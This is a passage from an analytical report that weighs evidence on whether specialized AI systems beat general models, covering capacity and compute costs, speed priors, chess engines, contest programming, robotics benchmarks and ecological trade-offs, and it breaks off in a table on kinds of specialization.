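Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, looked for signs that models reallocate their capacity as they grow. They trained small, medium and large models on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from small to large improved mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, but improved knowledge 4.3 times as much. They infer that models of different sizes divide their capacity between the two subjects differently. The result could also arise because mathematics benefits less from size after a certain point, which would fit the evidence that skills take less room than facts.

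The language results are more favorable to generalists than those in the table. With ten languages, the penalty was about 1.3, the same as in the third row, but removing it took only 1.75 times as many parameters, rather than 5.5 times. In Dai and Zheng's theory, the common basics are fixed, so all the additional capacity goes to separate skills. The language results would make more sense if skills shared more in larger models, but none of these studies tested that directly.

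### When finite capacity favors a specialist

A specialist has a clear advantage over a generalist if the generalist is no bigger, its other tasks have little in common with the specialist's, and more capacity would still improve the specialist's performance. The last condition can easily fail. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a trillion-parameter model would need less than 1% of its capacity to store the facts in the English Wikipedia and textbooks. A generalist of that size could store as many of these facts as a specialist and use the rest of its capacity for other subjects.

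Longpre and colleagues found a case where the specialist outperforms the generalist. They compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with models first trained on more than 400 languages and then fine-tuned on one. The fine-tuned models were ahead at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few subjects have that much text, since even the whole English Wikipedia has only 4.5 billion words.

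A phone or a small robot may have too little memory for a larger model, so a specialist could be the better choice. A developer with large data centers can add parameters instead. This normally increases the computation needed for each answer, but a *mixture-of-experts* model avoids much of the increase by sending each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such models with 32 subnetworks. The models used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary models of the same total size could store only about 1.3 times as many facts.

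## Finite compute: what breadth costs in training and in use

Premise 3 is that compute is finite, so breadth reduces performance. Breadth can require extra compute when a developer trains a model on many domains, when the model answers a query that requires only a little of its knowledge, and when a system hasn't yet identified the kind of problem it faces. Different people supply this compute at different times.

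| Cost | Who pays | What it grows with | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on many domains | The developer | Parameters multiplied by training text | Once per model |
| Running a model that carries unused knowledge | Whoever runs the model, and so its customers | Parameters in use multiplied by the length of the query and answer | Every query |
| Finding a method that suits the problem | Whoever runs the model | The number of methods it has to try | Once per kind of problem, or every time if it keeps no record |

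### Training on many domains

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations (additions and multiplications), and running it takes about 2N operations per token. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses these common estimates.

Suppose ten unrelated domains each need 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Training one specialist takes 6 × 10^22 operations, and training all ten takes 6 × 10^23. A generalist that matches them needs 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, so training it takes 6 × 10^24 operations, ten times as many as the ten specialists together. It takes more because every token about law also passes through the parameters that hold chemistry. If each token used only the tenth of the parameters that its own domain needs, the total would fall back to 6 × 10^23.

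Covering several domains takes much less compute when they share structure. By the formula from Longpre and colleagues, a model for four languages needs 1.4 times as many parameters as a model for one, but 32% less text per language. Training it therefore takes 1.4 × 4 × 0.68, or about 3.8, times as much compute as training a one-language model, slightly less than the four times needed for four separate models. However, each query to the larger model takes 1.4 times as much compute as a query to a one-language model.

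A developer with a fixed budget may have to give each domain less compute than a specialist would get. How much this hurts depends on whether the model would have learned more with more compute. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what happens to a row of 64 cells, each either on or off, after 48 applications of a simple rule. The models soon learned everything they could about one rule, made no progress on another, and kept improving on a third as training went on. A smaller share of the compute would have done much harm only with the third rule.

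The same researchers trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the players had reached it. Models trained with little compute learned about as much from either format, but those trained with more compute learned more from the harder one. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the models with little compute picked up only surface statistics. A generalist trained too briefly on a subject might likewise miss its deeper structure, even if it seemed fluent.

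### Running a model that carries unused knowledge

An ordinary, or *dense*, model uses every parameter to process every token. A dense model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 trillion operations per token, even to translate a menu. A translation specialist with 10 billion parameters needs a hundredth of that.

Using a model can easily take more compute than training it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and each token of use takes 2N, so use matches training after 3D tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens, or 450,000 for each of 100 million users. The developer of a model with few users should therefore worry mainly about training, but when a model has many users, even a small saving per query is valuable, so firms might shrink a generalist into a translation specialist.

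*Sparse activation*, the technique behind mixture-of-experts models, reduces the computation per token without narrowing what the model can do. A small component called a *router* scores the subnetworks for each token and selects the few that will process it. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, has about 120 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, according to *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026). It therefore needs about 10 billion operations per token, compared with about 240 billion for a dense model of the same size.

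The unused parameters still take up memory, but many users can share that memory in a data center. Specialized models can use sparse activation too, so it doesn't remove all their advantages. But the argument from running costs assumes that a model storing more knowledge must do more calculation for each answer, and sparse activation removes that requirement.

Goldfeder and colleagues regard the use of routing as an admission that uniform parameter sharing has limits. That describes the engineering fairly, but the model is still one system, and one developer trains all its parts together.

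### Finding the right method

A generalist that mixes the predictions of K specialists does at most log₂ K bits worse than the best of them, but running them all takes K times as much computation as running one. For a million specialists and a million predictions, that is 10^12 runs.

The generalist can avoid most of this computation by dropping specialists as they fail. Suppose every specialist predicts a definite yes or no, one of them is always right, and the rest are right half the time by chance. About half of the remaining wrong ones drop out after each observation, so each wrong specialist runs about twice on average. Over a million predictions, finding the right specialist takes about 2 million runs and using it takes another million, or three runs per prediction instead of a million. The search adds more computation per prediction when tasks are shorter. If the task changes after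 ten predictions, the average is about 200,000 runs per prediction. If even the best specialist sometimes makes mistakes, the generalist must drop specialists more cautiously.

Choosing a specialist before running any takes even less compute. The choice is easy when the request names the task, but harder when it gives few clues. A patient who complains of tiredness might need any of a dozen kinds of doctor, and a mathematician may not know which field a problem's solution will come from until an attempt succeeds.

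Cryptography provides an extreme example. A *pseudorandom generator* turns a short secret key into a long string of bits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the string has a million. Each possible key has a specialist that contains it and predicts its string perfectly. A mixture of all 2^128 specialists would lose at most 128 bits over the whole string, but nobody could run it. Finzi and colleagues prove that if such generators exist, as modern cryptography assumes, any fast program without the key must lose nearly one bit on every prediction, or almost a million in total.

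In this example, the specialist's enormous advantage comes from only 128 bits of information that the generalist lacks. Few ordinary tasks have structure that is this hard to discover. Even here, giving the generalist the key would remove the whole disadvantage without making it any narrower.

### Learners with limited time

Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that mixes the predictions of all programs, gives a short program a large weight even if it would take a billion years to run. A *speed prior* penalizes running time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analyzes it and introduces a variant. In the variant, a program of L bits that takes t steps has a weight of 2^(−L)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program's length.

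The following schedule approximates both. In round i, it runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i−L) steps, where L is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs get more time. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 (2^10) steps finishes in round 30. By the end of that round, the schedule has used about 62 billion steps, 61 million times as many as the program needs. For a 30-bit program with the same running time, the total is about 86 trillion. Neural networks that do useful work are billions of bits long, so nobody could find one this way. Training avoids this blind search by using errors on examples to decide how to change the parameters.

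Filan and colleagues prove that predictors based on either speed prior learn quickly when a sequence has no randomness and some program can compute it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. On any such sequence, the number of mistakes the predictors make grows only with the logarithm of the length.

However, neither predictor can run in polynomial time. If one could, another program could run it at each step and output the bit to which the predictor assigned lower probability. This program would also run in polynomial time, so the predictor should make few mistakes on its output. But the predictor would be wrong at every step, which is a contradiction.

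This supports premise 3 in an extreme case. A predictor that learns every quickly computable sequence must be slower than any program that produces one. But the class includes programs whose running time grows as the hundredth power of the sequence's length, and no one needs a generalist to cover all of those. Filan and colleagues also describe a 1989 result by Vladimir Vovk, which shows that a single polynomial-time predictor can handle all programs within limits on length and running time set in advance. That predictor may still be much slower than each specialist, but the theory does not rule out a broad system that runs in practical time.

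Time limits also change what counts as knowledge. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its training method and the rules of chess fit into a short program, so by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity, the trained network contains almost no information beyond them. But a player with only the rules and the method would have to repeat thousands of hours of computation on specialized chips before making its first good move.

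Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called *epiplexity* to capture the difference. They pick the program that minimizes its own length plus its expected loss on the data, out of all programs that can run within a set time. The length of that program is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with that much time can use. With a generous time limit, the best program might be AlphaZero's short training method, but with a strict limit it would have to contain the results of the training.

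A specialist's advantage can therefore come from having stored the results of earlier calculations. A generalist could store the same results, which takes capacity, or work them out again for every query, which takes far more compute. Ebtekar and colleagues avoid this choice by assuming unlimited computing time in their guarantee for generalists. For real systems, they suggest aiming for the guarantee when the generalist's compute budget "greatly exceeds that of an expert", but they don't say by how much. Premise 5 compares a generalist and a specialist with equal resources, so the guarantee doesn't refute it.

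### Does planning need specialists?

Goldfeder and colleagues say that much of what people mean by an AI that can "do anything" is planning. They cite a 1994 paper by Tom Bylander and 1998 work by Michael Littman and colleagues on how hard planning is in the worst case. Bylander's paper covers problems in which each action changes some of a set of true-or-false facts, and the 1998 work covers planning when actions have uncertain results. With only 50 facts, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, possible situations, and no known method solves every problem of this kind in a reasonable time as the number of facts grows.

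Worst-case hardness is a property of a set of problems, whatever program is trying to solve them. If a factory's scheduling problems are as hard as planning in general, a program that only schedules that factory will struggle too, and its lack of other abilities won't help. A specialist avoids this worst-case difficulty only if the problems in its specialty are easier.

Suppose the 50 facts are the positions of 50 light switches, and each action flips one switch. There are still 10^15 situations, but a planner can treat each switch separately and never needs more than 50 actions. A lighting specialist would have this shortcut built in. A generalist could find it by checking that each action on the list changes only one fact, which takes almost no time.

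Some shortcuts are harder to spot. The designers of a warehouse system may know that two robots never need the same aisle, while a generalist might have no quick way to tell. It could try several planning methods side by side, giving each an equal share of its time. With ten methods, it would take about ten times as long as the best method alone. If it recorded which method worked, it would need the extra time only once for each warehouse.

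Goldfeder and colleagues accept that planning is often possible in practice, and conclude only that generality across arbitrary environments "has no reason to be computationally cheap". This is true, but an AI could do every human job without having to plan in arbitrary environments. The hardness results are a reason to expect a generalist to spend some time looking for structure that a specialist already knows, but they don't limit how many kinds of work it can do.

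### A chess engine against a general language model

Chess allows a direct comparison because engines and language models can play each other. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each language model play 32 games against eight engine opponents and placed the results on the rating scale of Lichess, a chess website. On such scales, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in their games.

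Stockfish is a chess engine that searches through possible continuations. GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro are general models from OpenAI and Google. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by joining a chess network to a small language model.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 10 positions per move | 1978 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
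| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |

With a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.6-Sol plays chess about as well as Stockfish examining 100 positions per move. At 3,000 positions per move, Stockfish should score about 97.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ratings based on 32 games are rough, but *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* reports a similar result for Gemini, whose median final position was even in 20 games against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200.

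Leela, the chess network inside QUEEN, has 240 million parameters and reads the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. Choosing a move therefore takes about 2 × 240 million × 64, or 31 billion, operations. Even without searching ahead, Leela plays at a nearly superhuman level, and better than QUEEN.

A general model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would need 200 billion operations per token, over six times as many as Leela needs for a whole move. If it wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before moving, it would need about 65,000 times as many. These sizes are illustrative, since OpenAI and Google don't publish theirs, but what these models cost to run also suggests a large gap. A game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost Bhaskar and colleagues more than $15, or about 37 cents per move in a 40-move game.

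A smaller general model doesn't solve the problem. GPT-OSS 120B uses about as much computation for three tokens as Leela uses for a move. Against Stockfish limited to a rating of 1320, GPT-OSS ended up in positions about as bad as a random player's.

General models have improved quickly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the rated models, OpenAI's o3, was better than the average Chess.com player. But the chess specialist's advantage in compute per move is still so large that no plausible correction to these estimates would remove it.

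The advantage seems to come more from the choice of training data than from the network's design. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model, which was designed for general language, reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess. The set of opponents was different, so this rating isn't exactly comparable with those in the table.

Stored knowledge may also explain where general models go wrong. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had eleven general models play chess without tools. The models were roughly level in the opening, but their performance diverged in the middle of the game. The weaker ones also attempted more illegal moves later on, which the researchers attribute partly to memorized openings. Once a game leaves familiar positions, a model has to calculate, and calculating in words takes a lot of compute.

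The same study shows that general models have uneven skills. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest chess rating but lost chips overall at poker, while GPT-5.2 came fourth at chess and won the most at poker. A low score in one game may therefore reflect what a developer chose to train for, as well as the skill a model loses by covering many tasks.

A generalist could in principle have Leela's skill with little extra compute. Leela's parameters would take up 0.024% of a model with a trillion parameters, and a router could leave them idle whenever the subject wasn't chess. A generalist could also call a separate chess engine as a tool. QUEEN, a small step toward such a generalist, combines Leela with a language model that has 3 billion parameters and had little or no chess training. Without Leela, the system lost every game even after training on chess questions and sample explanations. With Leela, it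 started at a rating of 1782 and gained 915 points over seven further rounds of training.

QUEEN was weaker than the general models at explaining chess ideas. GPT-5.6-Sol graded the explanations for their use of concepts such as forks and pins, and gave QUEEN's 2.76 out of 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 3.30, and its own explanations 3.61. The grader may have favored its own style, but it also ranked Gemini well above QUEEN. The best system for choosing a move, however, was a specialist that uses very little compute.

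## Whether the trade-off grows above human level

Breadth reduces performance somewhat, as the chess engines show, but general models have already taken over much of the work that separate systems used to do. Anyone who expects specialists to regain the lead therefore needs premise 4, that this loss matters more above human level than below it. If the loss stays the same or shrinks, there is no reason to expect specialists to regain it when AI passes human level.

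The formulas for capacity and compute don't change at human level. A model's loss falls smoothly as its parameters and data increase, whether or not it has passed the best person in a field. The case for premise 4 therefore has to be based on something else that changes near human level, such as where the training data come from or what customers will pay for.

### Why the gap might widen

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system can improve more at a task by concentrating on it. This is a reason to expect a gap between specialists and generalists at every level of ability, but it doesn't explain why the gap should grow. A better reason to expect growth is that fields may have less in common at advanced levels than at early ones. Medical students and law students both benefit from learning to read closely and to reason about probability, but a surgeon who wants to become better at surgery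 has to practice things that are no use to a judge.

The trade-off could grow above human level because of how models learn. People have written about nearly every field, so a developer can train one model on all of this text at once, but no such text exists for skills that nobody has. Goldfeder and colleagues mention self-play, evolutionary search and exploration in simulation as ways to surpass people without imitating them. Much of this practice, such as a chess program's games against itself, is useful in only one field.

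Suppose, for example, that the first 60 units of training go to skills that ten fields share, and that any further shared training has no effect. A specialist uses the rest of its training on one field, while a generalist divides the rest evenly among all ten. After x units of field-specific training, the error rate in that field is 100/(10 + x) percent.

| Total budget | Specialist's error | Generalist's error | Difference in points | Ratio |
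|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.96% | 0.86 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.100% | 0.09 | 9.9 |

The specialist starts to outperform the generalist once the shared gains run out. Whether the gap then keeps growing depends on how we measure it. The difference between their error rates rises to 5.1 percentage points and later falls below a tenth of a point. The ratio of their error rates keeps rising toward ten, so with the largest budget the generalist makes almost ten mistakes for each one the specialist makes.

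Which measure matters depends on the work. A traveler would hardly notice whether a translation program gets one sentence wrong in 1,000 or one in 10,000. But a trading firm may lose nearly every deal to a rival whose program is slightly faster. Competition that rewards such small leads would make premise 4 true even if the difference in ability were shrinking.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to competition, but a different kind, in which firms disappear if they fall below a performance threshold. A generalist above the threshold would survive, even if a specialist performed better.

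### Why it might narrow

The example assumes that shared training stops helping after 60 units. This may be wrong, because the skills that produce new knowledge are general. Planning an experiment, writing the software to run it and spotting a flaw in the result are useful skills in both chemistry and economics. Suppose broader training kept improving such skills until each unit of field-specific training achieved ten times as much. The generalist's 94 units in each field would then achieve as much as the specialist's 940, and the gap at a budget of 1,000 would close.

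A specialist made by fine-tuning a generalist would start with the generalist's research and reasoning skills, so this argument works best against specialists that learn only from data about their own field.

Budgets also grow, sometimes unequally. A firm that can sell one model in ten markets may be able to spend ten times as much on it as a firm that sells in only one. In the table, a generalist with 1,000 units has an error rate of 0.96%, less than half that of a specialist with 100. This doesn't refute premise 5, which compares systems with equal resources, but customers can only choose between the systems that firms build, and those may have had unequal resources.

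Some tasks also have a ceiling. Nobody can beat perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and a program that always adds whole numbers correctly can't become more accurate. Once a generalist reaches such a ceiling, a specialist can only be faster or cheaper to run. Drug design and mathematical research have no obvious ceiling, so a specialist with a small advantage there could keep getting better results.

### What ecologists found

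To support their analogy with biology, Goldfeder and colleagues cite *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions* (Forister, Dyer and colleagues, 2012) for the statement that a generalist organism never has the ideal combination of traits for any one environment. The review describes this as an assumption that biologists had often built into their models, and reports that most experiments had failed to support it.

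In a typical experiment, biologists raise insect siblings on different plants. If the genes that help on one plant do harm on another, families that thrive on the first should struggle on the second. Forister and colleagues found that the correlations between families' performance on different plants were nearly always positive or not significantly different from zero. Some families were more vigorous on every plant. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite a 1988 review by Futuyma and Moreno as evidence of persistent trade-offs, but according to Forister and colleagues, that review suggested genetic trade-offs in host plant use might be uncommon.

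Later work didn't change this conclusion much. Hardy, Kaczvinsky and colleagues (2020), in *What We Don’t Know About Diet-Breadth Evolution in Herbivorous Insects*, found "strikingly little genetic evidence" for such trade-offs despite extensive investigation. Their list, which isn't exhaustive, has five studies for them and six against. Some of the clear cases involve body shape. For example, a soapberry bug with a shorter beak does better on some plants and worse on others. More often, the genes that biologists identify affect performance on one plant but not on the others.

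The trade-offs could still exist, since comparisons between siblings are a weak test and a few harmful genes would be hard to find. Field experiments give slightly more support for them. *A Quantitative Survey of Local Adaptation and Fitness Trade-Offs* (Hereford, 2009) covers 74 studies in which biologists moved organisms, mostly plants, between the home sites of different populations. The natives did at least as well as the newcomers in 71% of comparisons, and their average advantage in relative fitness was 45%. But populations with a large advantage at home did only slightly worse away from home, which Hereford interprets as a weak trade-off. He also cites a laboratory study of bacteria adapting to new temperatures, where a third of the experiments showed no trade-off.

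Yet most plant-eating insects are specialists, so specialization can be common even where breadth has little measurable effect on ability. One proposed reason is that insects have small nervous systems, and an insect that looks for fewer kinds of plant can choose faster and better. A small translation model has a similar advantage, since it costs less to run than a generalist that translates equally well.

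In *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion*, Bono, Draghi and Turner propose an idea closer to premise 4. They accept that some generalists have no immediate disadvantage from their breadth, but suggest that generalists adapt more slowly. If only a tenth of a population's reproduction takes place in one environment, natural selection favors a mutation that helps only there about a tenth as strongly as it would in a population that always lived there. The population then falls behind specialists whenever conditions keep changing.

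They support this with experiments on a virus that infects bacteria. Some mutations that let it infect new hosts made it grow less well on its usual host, but others did no harm or even helped. When both kinds of host were present, the specialists evolved faster on the usual one. Bono and colleagues say nobody has yet tested the whole hypothesis directly.

The same could happen in AI wherever the best system keeps changing, as when attackers and defenders respond to each other in computer security. But a developer can add data and compute for a field where progress is slow, whereas a population of viruses can't produce more offspring in the environment where it is falling behind just because it is falling behind there. The biology is a reason to measure how fast generalists and specialists improve, but it doesn't show which will improve faster in AI.

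### From olympiad systems to open problems

In mathematics, general models overtook specialized ones within a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

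In July 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. OpenAI described its system as a general reasoning model, while Google DeepMind said it had given Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions.

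This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the 2025 models also benefited from a year of progress in training methods. And both still scored below the best contestants, several of whom had perfect scores. The proofs of famous open problems in 2026 are better evidence about ability above human level. But several came from unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell how much those models' training focused on mathematics.

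### A contest programmer and its successor

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, between three of the company's systems on programming. The first, o1, was a general model trained to reason step by step. The second, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 specialized for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest. OpenAI gave it more training on programming problems and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing among thousands of candidate solutions. The third, o3, was a later general model that used no such procedure.

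| System | Type | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General | 1673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi | Specially trained | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | General | 2724 | 396 |

Specialization added 541 rating points to o1, but the next general model, o3, scored another 510 points higher without it. At the IOI, o3 passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 points under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, while the specialized o1-ioi needed 10,000. o3 had even learned part of what the engineers had designed by hand. On difficult problems, it often wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check the answers of its faster one.

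However, o3 had much more training compute than o1, so the comparison shows only that a newer generalist can beat an older specialist. It doesn't show that specialization had stopped helping, because OpenAI might have gotten an even better result by specializing o3 in the same way.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA come closer to answering this in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, because they test the same models with and without contest training. They fine-tuned two models, with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, on solutions written by larger or stronger general models, which they call teachers. The table gives the share of points each model earned on the IOI 2025 problems from a single attempt.

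| Model size | Teacher | Before contest training | After | Teacher's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21.7% | 48.5% | 55.3% |
| 550 billion | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 50.7% | 55.3% |
| 550 billion | GLM-5.2 | 45.5% | 59.4% | 66.0% |

With the same teacher, contest training added 26.8 points to the small model but only 5.2 to the large one. This is weak evidence that specialization helps less as models improve, because the small model got more training. It went through 1.2 million solutions three times and then practiced on problems with automatic scoring, while the large one went through about 478,000 solutions once. A better teacher also raised the large model's gain to 13.9 points, so the 5.2-point gain understated how much it could still learn.

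On the olympiad problems, the specialist in all three cases scored below the general model that taught it. However, both models that learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash outscored it on a separate collection of contest problems. Switching to the better teacher raised the large model's olympiad score by 8.7 points, more than the 5.2 points it had gained from contest training with the first teacher.

During IOI 2026, the large specialist model scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. As far as Ficek and colleagues know, no AI system had done this before. The model worked under the same time limits as the contestants but used up to 760 high-end chips to write and compare candidate programs. This is a superhuman result for a specially trained system, but there is no score for a general model with the same chips and search procedure to compare it with.

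A general model can also use such a procedure well. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They generated many solutions, grouped those that behaved alike and ranked the groups.

### Robots that language models can drive

In robotics, specialized models recently lost their lead over general language models, though many people had expected them to keep it. The specialized models learn from recordings of robots at work and usually output movements directly. General language models mostly control robots by processing camera images and writing code or commands.

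*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, with the best published systems on 12 robot benchmarks. The model could study the demonstrations that developers normally use to train dedicated models, but it wrote itself notes and small programs instead of updating its parameters. With the normal limit on the number of steps, it matched or beat the best published result on most benchmarks. In one set of tests, studying the demonstrations raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%.

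This is good evidence that general skills can carry over to a specialist's field, given access to the specialist's data. But the demonstrations helped less as tasks became less like the ones demonstrated, and GPT-6 Astra used far more time and money than would be practical in a business. GPT-6 Astra alone also did worse than a combination in which a dedicated robot model proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra checked and corrected them before the robot moved.

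General models have improved quickly since then. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot systems by their results on shared benchmarks. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places, ahead of every dedicated model. Dedicated models were still improving, but more slowly. The leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed rival grew by a factor of 2.4 from August 2025 to August 2026, then by a factor of more than nine in the next three months.

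It isn't clear how general the leaders' training was. Playground found that a language model's skill at coding usually predicts its skill with robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra did far better with robots than its coding scores would suggest. Playground says some developers may well have fine-tuned their models for robots, though public results can't confirm it. If they have, the leaders are still generalists by this definition, since the same model can also write essays and prove theorems, but the special training would explain part of their lead.

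Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how much these models still have to improve. The company gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

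GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart, so no specialist could have beaten its success rate on those three tasks. But all three models failed the laundry task, with no items in the washing machine at the end of any attempt. Artificial Analysis tested no dedicated robot models, so its results measure the progress of generalists but don't show whether a specialist would do better.

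Tests on real robots also suggest fast progress from a low level. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a test by the robotics company XDOF with 16 tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. In another test with real robots, Playground found that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

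Part of the remaining difficulty is fine control. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. People can do nearly all of these household tasks easily, so the robot results count against specialists below human level but don't test premise 4.

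### Folding proteins and folding laundry

AlphaFold is the strongest case for specialization, because it predicts protein shapes far better than people do and its developers designed and trained it for that purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one AI could match specialists at folding both proteins and laundry, and they don't think more computing power will remove the need to specialize. They accept that developers will need to know less about proteins as computing power grows, but they expect a system to do better if it learns only about proteins.

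In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun likewise observes that the current models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentions a hope that future models will make a wider range of scientific predictions. He also expects that a model could start with general training on data from many sources and then need only a little data from a particular experiment, in which case its specialization would build on shared knowledge.

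AlphaFold's success shows that a specialist can be superhuman, but not how much it gained from being narrow, because the programs it beat were also specialists in protein structure. Measuring that gain would require giving a generalist the same protein data, a suitable way to represent molecules and enough compute, then seeing how far it fell short of AlphaFold. Laundry can't provide the evidence yet, since general models still struggle to load a washing machine.

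### What the comparisons have in common

The next table brings together the leading systems and how they learned, including the chess engines from the discussion of compute.

| Comparison | System ahead | Type | Level compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics olympiads, 2024 and 2025 | Gemini and an OpenAI model | General, with extra mathematical training for Gemini | Gold medal, below the best contestants |
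| Famous open problems, 2026 | Several unreleased models | Undisclosed | Beyond what people had proved |
| Programming, o1-ioi and o3 | o3 | General, with more training compute | Near the best |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model | Specially trained | Above the best contestant |
| Robot benchmarks, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | General, with possible undisclosed robot training | Well below |
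| Chess | Stockfish | Specialist | Far above |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold | Specialist | Far above |

This seems to support premise 4. In every field where the leading AI is confirmed to be a generalist, it performs below or close to the level of the best people, and specialists lead in most of the fields where AI is clearly superhuman. The 2026 proofs might be an exception, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

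These fields may instead have superhuman specialists because developers worked on them first. A computer can score a chess game or a contest program automatically, and scientists had already measured many protein structures that predictions could be checked against. Easy, reliable scoring helps developers train any system to a superhuman level, and it also helps them build specialists. Generalists may catch up, as they did in contest mathematics. The table is consistent with both this explanation and a trade-off that grows with ability.

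### A fair test

A fair test would take two copies of one general model and train one further on a single field, such as protein structure. The other would get the same amount of further training spread over ten fields, with access to the same protein data. Both would answer the same new questions with the same compute per question and the same tools. The questions would have to be too hard for either copy to answer them all correctly, and the answers would have to be checkable even when no person could have found them.

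The researchers would repeat this in several fields and with each new generation of models, from below human level to well above it. The difference in scores could shrink while the ratio of errors grew, so they should also measure how much more training compute the broad copy needs to match the narrow one. In the invented example with ten fields, a generalist needs 4.6 times as much compute to match a specialist trained with 100 units, and 9.5 times as much to match one trained with 1,000. If this ratio also rose as real models passed human level, that would support premise 4, while a steady or falling ratio would count against it.

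None of these studies ran that test. Ficek and colleagues came closest by measuring the same models before and after specialization, at two sizes. But they gave the two sizes different amounts of contest training, and they didn't give any copy an equal amount of extra training on a broad mixture. They also tested only one generation of models in one field. AI companies have what they need to run the full test, and may have done so privately.

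## Whether specialized skills mean many separate AI systems

Premise 5, that the best system for every task is a specialist, does not imply premise 6, that there will be many distinct AI systems. Superhuman specialists could all be parts of one AI or belong to one company, just as one hospital employs surgeons, radiologists and pharmacists.

### Four kinds of specialization

People use the word "specialist" for things that differ in how independent they are.

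| What is specialized | Example | Who or what decides its work |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one model | The subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model | The model's router |
| Tools | A chess engine that a language model can call | Whoever calls the tool |
| Copies of one model with different training | A coding model and a mathematics model made from the same base | The company that owns the base |
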